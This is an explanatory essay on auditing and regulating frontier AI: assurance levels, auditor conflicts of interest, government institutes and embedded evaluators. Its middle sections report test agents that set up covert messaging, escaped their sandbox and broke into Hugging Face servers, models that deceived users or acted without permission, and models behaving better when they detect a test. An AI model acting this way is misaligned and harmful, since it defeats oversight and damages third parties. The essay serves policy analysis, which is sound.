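An audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a company's public model is well protected, but the company's engineers use a more capable, unfiltered version that has access to the company's code. A week after the audit, a product team relaxes the public model's filter because customers have complained about refusals. The audit report is still accurate about what the auditor saw, but it doesn't cover the company's main risks.

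Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies and state how much confidence their findings deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Questions and answers from several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
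| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internal data; extensive documents; staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

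They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks whether the company applied its own release rules. AAL-3 looked very difficult in January 2026, and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They compare AAL-4 to the verification of an arms-control treaty, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

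The authors call their cost estimates highly uncertain, but a $1 million audit would take only 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of a company at California's $500 million threshold, so cost is a weak objection to requiring audits of large developers. Finding enough qualified auditors is probably harder than paying them. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper's levels are still useful to legislators, because "audit" in a statute could mean anything from three weeks of questions to years of monitoring. Illinois lets auditors decide how to audit, so two clean reports there could rest on very different evidence.

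Most outside testing in late 2025 did not even reach AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, usually tested a model once, and worked under confidential contracts. Developers sometimes did not name their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 assessments.

### Who chooses and pays

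Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator in that position can choose an easier test or leave an awkward finding out of the summary without falsifying anything.

Nobody has measured how much this distorts AI evaluations. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

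Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire an auditor every year, and each plant chose and paid its own. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some of the measurements.

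The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put 233 of them under a new system. The other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
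4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

To check how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to a random sample of the plants that had kept it. Auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

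The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the improvement came from the system and not from better auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, and those under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.) The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. A truthful report could seriously hurt their business, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had temporarily cut off the water or electricity of almost 10 percent of plants.

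### What carries over to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, since a developer that picks and pays its evaluator can pick a different one next year. Formal rules did not solve this problem in Gujarat, and they may not solve it in Illinois either. An Illinois auditor can obey the act's rules on financial interests and fees and still want to please the developer, because the developer chooses the auditor.

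Measurement makes the comparison difficult. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same instruments should get similar readings, and the law sets the limit. AI has no equivalent measurement or legal limit. Suppose two honest teams each give the invented company's model twenty attempts at the mock attack, and its true success rate is 35 percent. By chance alone, their results will differ by three or more successes about 40 percent of the time. One team might report seven successes, above the company's 25 percent threshold, while the other reports four, below it. Different tools or token budgets could widen the gap.

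A public scheme that paid AI evaluators for agreeing with a second team, as Gujarat did, would partly reward luck. It could also encourage evaluators to use the same familiar test and all miss the same danger. Matt Schruers of the technology trade group CCIA made a related point at the panel Keith covered, arguing that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures. He suggested starting with established standards bodies.

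Parts of an AI audit are much more like measuring pollution, though. If one auditor counts the runs in a company's logs, a second auditor should get the same number. Random rechecks would therefore work better for compliance audits like Illinois's than for judgments about whether a model is safe.

Random assignment also works less well when there are only a few companies and evaluators specialise. A team excellent at simulated cyberattacks may know little about biological viruses. A public body could get much of the benefit of random assignment by choosing a suitable evaluator, as long as the developer had no say in the choice.

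J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, thinks it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of these reforms would have similar effects elsewhere, but Duflo and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to other sectors. They also tested all four changes as one package, so a state that adopted only the central fund might not see the same improvement. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment a requirement, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

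The fall in pollution is the result AI law is currently least likely to reproduce. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. California's SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a release, so an accurate report that a model is dangerous might change nothing there unless the developer's own framework forbade the release.

### Shared funds and public tests

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. She proposed that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. A pool would weaken the financial tie between evaluators and developers without requiring agreement on how to measure danger. Evaluators would still need access, however, so a developer could punish a critical report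 by refusing to cooperate next time.

An evaluator can also fund some of its own work. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models for AI developers, launched a public tracker of how models perform on safety tests. It pays for these tests itself, keeps editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. In the first results, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking, or exploiting the scoring without doing the task. Gray Swan says it has worked with leading developers for years, which could have affected its choice of tests. It has released the underlying results, so other researchers can at least check them.

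### The American institute

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still may not be fully independent. CAISI, which began in 2023 as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration has renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

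By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give it early access, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta was not on the list, although Tom's Hardware describes the five companies as every major American frontier developer. The number of evaluations also doesn't show how deeply CAISI examined each model.

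CAISI had three leaders in about four months. In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Burns's removal points to a recruitment problem. Many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that distrusts such people will struggle to find experts.

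CAISI still had no permanent director in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Its budget of $10 million a year would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, if the centre did nothing else.

In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

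Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both effects are possible. These reports contain no claim that officials have changed a result, but outsiders could not tell if they had as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

A statute could protect CAISI better by setting its duties and funding. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). To protect CAISI's independence, a statute would also have to specify who can dismiss the director and who decides what to publish.

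### The British institute

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies around $80 million a year for the British institute. UK AISI has used its resources to build and run demanding tests, such as the 32-step network attack, and publishes many of the results, including some that embarrass developers.

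The British institute has no legal power to demand a model, however. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it has some of the same reasons as a private evaluator to stay on good terms with them. Even so, Brundage and colleagues mention that government institutes have seen models' written reasoning and developers' internal documents, which few other outsiders have seen. But a developer with an unusually dangerous model would have the strongest reason to withhold it, and British law would allow the developer to do so.

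Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligence. They doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists to keep up with the industry, and they don't want one institution to control all oversight. CAISI's year supports their doubts about relying on a single government body. But private auditors can't easily replace a government institute in areas such as nuclear weapons, where a realistic test may require classified knowledge.

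### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period. The evaluator could watch training, examine models that only employees use and see how managers respond to a worrying result, rather than just receiving a finished model a few weeks before release. OpenAI had started some version of this by mid-November, when the blogger Zvi mentioned its "somewhat embedded evaluators" in *AI #195*.

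Working so closely with a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who works with the safety team every day may come to see a delayed launch as the team does. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and they want someone other than the developer to fund the deepest audits.

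More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that September calling for standards for independent evaluation. They want evaluators to have full control over what they publish, disclose conflicts of interest, and get the same access as the company's own safety employees. They also suggest that each company give several evaluation groups access, which would make it harder to suppress bad news by excluding one group, because the others might report the same problem. Some signatories are evaluators who would gain work from these standards, but giving several groups access would also expose them to more competition.

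Experts disagree about whether a legal duty would improve these evaluations. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements would stop companies from staging tests merely to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. His warning applies most to a law that lists a few fixed tests. A company would find it harder to do the minimum if an independent evaluator could choose the tests and publish the results.

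Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators and whether to define an adequate audit. It is unclear whether the group met that deadline. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* appeared on 10 November and covers some of the same questions. But Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present it as a guide to implementing laws such as SB 53, and they do not describe it in the summary as the group's recommendations.

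## What else must a rule contain for testing to work?

Even an honest evaluator with full access cannot prevent harm during the test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A check before release would not have stopped them, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

### Harm during the tests

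The agents were supposed to work separately on security puzzles, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and then to reach the internet through it. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. They used passwords they found exposed online and previously unknown software flaws to get into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data.

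Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It could have known much earlier, because one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant. Their staff rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed.

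OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the six days OpenAI took to notice the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest of them in April.

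Capability tests are dangerous partly because testers remove a model's protections to see everything it can do. After the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software used in ordinary ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. A law that requires thorough capability tests without requiring developers to contain them could therefore increase the risk.

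A check at release also comes too late to catch problems during training, when OpenAI's agents first reached the internet, or while a company's own staff are using a model.

### Before anyone outside has the model

Containment limits the damage when a model misbehaves in a test. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models try to break out of its test systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it will miss any weaknesses those models can't find.

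Someone also has to monitor the tests. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

The design of the test mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93 percent of the puzzles that agents discussed on their message board. Testers should give models credit for reporting that a task is impossible, because this reduces the incentive to cheat.

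A check before internal use covers models that a company's employees use before any outside release. An engineer may give such a model access to the company's code, which a customer would never do. OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before employees use a model for practical work, and another before outside release. However, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI can therefore drop the broader internal review without violating that framework.

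Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to make such checks compulsory. On 30 November he proposed that developers assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and again when they begin using it internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he also wants developers to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would give people time to study the model first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

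### When the result is bad

A rule should also state in advance what happens after a bad result, in the if-then form that Holden Karnofsky proposed. For the invented company with the mock office network, it might read: "If the model steals the file in at least five of twenty runs, the company may not give it to staff or customers until an outside team has tested stronger protections." The company could still argue that the test was faulty, but it could not decide afterwards that five thefts were acceptable.

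Company policies do not provide the same certainty, because a company that writes its own limits can rewrite them when a model gets close. In December 2023 OpenAI said it would release only models that it rated "medium" or "low" for catastrophic risk, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*. In August 2026, as its models reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported. It released Astra the next month. The release may not have broken the 2023 rule, which took a model's safeguards into account.

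Companies do sometimes act on test results that cost them money. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without permission. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account. The tests found a real problem even though models can behave better when they detect signs of a test. But no law required OpenAI to act on the results, and a company closer to bankruptcy might have released the model.

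A rule must also give someone other than the developer the authority to halt a system when the developer won't. A halt order is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, one of the bills before Congress, would require companies to maintain a way to suspend their systems, including by cutting off users, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). No developer can recall copied weights, so the authority is most useful before the weights are copied.

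The conditions for using this authority matter as much as having it. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the federal government block a model, but only for an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that only the Commerce Department could request an order and only federal judges in Washington could grant one. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so officials could have used this power to stop OpenAI's tests only by showing that something far worse was imminent.

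### After the test

Incident reports let companies and regulators learn from another company's mistakes if the law covers near misses. SB 53 mostly does not cover them. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualified, and could more easily argue that the warnings in May did not. Yet a report in May would have been the most useful, because there was still time to prevent the attack. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt dangerous models, and liability rules.

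Monitoring after release can reveal faults that are too rare to appear in tests, as well as misbehaviour that a model shows only when it detects no sign of a test. OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings. Evidence from monitoring can affect a legal decision only if the rule allows that decision to be reopened. Otherwise a model that passed in March could remain approved in June despite hundreds of alarming reports.

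Retesting deals with changes to the model itself. METR's comparison of three early company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that the policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI's first framework called for new tests at least every time the effective computation used in training doubled. (Effective computation also counts gains from better methods.) The gaps between these tests grow as training goes on. If a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace, the last doubling runs from day 50 to day 100, so a developer could go half the run without a required test.

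A testing schedule based only on computation would also miss cases where a developer gives an unchanged model internet access or loosens its filter. A rule could require a new test after any change that makes the old result unreliable, with a short check to decide whether a minor update needs a full test.

### Safety cases

These pieces are easier to judge together, and a developer can combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that the developer has to say why it thinks its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Under an ordinary testing rule, by contrast, a developer may go ahead simply because nobody found a problem.

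Suppose the invented company claims that criminals cannot use its model to take over a business network. It might break this into four smaller claims: the filter blocks requests for attacks, the company detects people who split an attack into harmless-looking steps, it bans them quickly, and thieves cannot copy the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a safeguard evaluation for the filter. If the argument depends on all four claims, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, chance of holding. Splitting the case into claims shows reviewers where it is weakest, but they still have to judge whether the company has left out a necessary claim.

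On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying this idea to training. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which they reward a model for successful work. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

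卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the proposed procedure. Someone outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the team's case for the run, and the team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a serious alarm during training, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI publishes its findings after a serious incident.

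A dissenting report might have helped in July by giving its writer a reason to ask whether anyone had seen agents reach the internet. But OpenAI's executives hold all the vetoes, and the guidelines do not cover internal or external use of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. A legislature that wanted to rely on safety cases would have to decide who outside the company can reject one.

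People who agree that testing is useful still disagree about how much a law should rest on it. There are four main positions.

### Approval before release

Under the first approach, a developer must show that a model is acceptably safe before selling it, as a drug company must with a medicine. Kevin Hassett suggested this at the White House in May 2026. Amodei took up the idea in June, using aircraft as his example. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

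Haydn Belfield went further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), suggesting that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. At release, regulators could demand more tests, stronger protections or further training. Governments could keep advanced chips from companies that refused to take part. Approving training runs in advance would cover cases like OpenAI's, where the harm came before any release, but it would also require regulators to judge a model that does not exist yet.

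Approval would lose most of its value if models that passed the tests caused as many incidents in use as models that failed them. This could happen because a language model, unlike a medicine, can sometimes detect that it is being tested. Nobody has yet compared the two groups, and a strict approval system would make that hard because failed models would never reach the public.

### Disclosure and audit first

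Others would first require developers to publish their plans and results, and have outsiders check them. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei took this view in June 2025, when he called for a national transparency standard. He later said that the risks had not been clear enough for precise rules, and that the Mythos model's effect on cybersecurity had changed his mind.

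Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still defend disclosure as a critical first step that can inform stricter laws later. They also want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

It would damage them most if clear warnings reached people with the power to act and nothing changed. OpenAI's internal warnings in May are a small example. A disclosure law would not have helped there unless someone had first recognised what the agents were doing. The public record is more mixed, since Illinois acted soon after the Mythos announcement and Congress did not.

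### Stopping at a limit

A third group thinks tests cannot support a decision to go ahead with the most capable systems. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the technical case in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). They accept that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities and, with enough effort, assess some risks of misuse. But they argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. They conclude that society should not rely on evaluations as its main protection. The paper recommends modest improvements, while their institute has called for an international halt.

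In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project apply similar reasoning to Amodei's November proposals. They say case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies could continue to act dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

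A ban still needs a way to tell when a developer has reached the limit. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. If officials use a capability test to decide whether a system meets that definition, they need an upper bound on its capabilities, which Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot give. They could count computation instead, but a fixed limit would become less protective as algorithms improved.

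OpenAI had the same difficulty with a milder proposal. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested adjustable limits on capability. Companies would show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

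The case for stopping would be much weaker if researchers could reliably detect hidden objectives, or could show that containment holds when very capable models try hard to escape. The incidents of 2026 suggest that containment does not hold, although better precautions might have prevented them.

### Regulating uses and assigning liability

A fourth view is that the law should regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. In June 2024 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, wrote that SB 1047 made the mistake of regulating a technology instead of its applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. On this view, legislators should ban harmful uses and let courts make those responsible pay for the damage. Developers would then test their models to avoid lawsuits, and they could choose better tests than a legislature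 would.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in rules on use, because nobody chose to use OpenAI's agents for it. Liability covers that case, since OpenAI could owe compensation even though no human ordered the attack. But liability works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion. It has a financial reason to spend up to $1 billion on prevention, while society would want it to spend as much as $20 billion.

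Gabriel Weil tried to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by proposing that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face break-in might be such an accident. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and testers face much the same difficulty.

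A legislature can rely less on liability alone the more likely it is that AI's worst harms would exceed what a developer or its insurer could pay. Many people therefore want liability in addition to other rules. Representative Ro Khanna has called for civil and criminal liability together with a ban on self-improving AI, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei would keep developers liable for carelessness even if they followed every regulation.

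### Can a strong rule pass?

Leading developers already test their models, so a duty to test costs them little. They have much more reason to fight a power to stop a release, which could block a product they have spent billions on. A sponsor who needs votes can give up that power and still have a bill about testing.

The American cases mostly fit this pattern. California and New York lost their release bans but kept their disclosure duties. President Trump signed an order making access voluntary, though an early draft had reportedly required it. Illinois kept its audit requirement, but auditors there have no power over releases.

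Yet legislators in both states voted for the bans before their governors stopped them, so these cases do not show that a strong rule cannot win a majority. Two states are also a small sample.

The European Union is the clearest exception. Its AI Act passed with a power to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the Digital Omnibus left that power in place while postponing the rules for high-risk systems. One possible reason is that European authorities could already withdraw unsafe products such as toys and machinery, so the power was less new there. The Commission has been able to use it on AI models only since August 2026, and may be reluctant to do so.

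Members of both parties have sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to halt, but Congress has not passed it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's October draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. In November, Amodei published an essay that proposed letting officials stop internal training as well as releases. Bullock then noted that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws, and suggested writing the bill that the essay describes to make Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.
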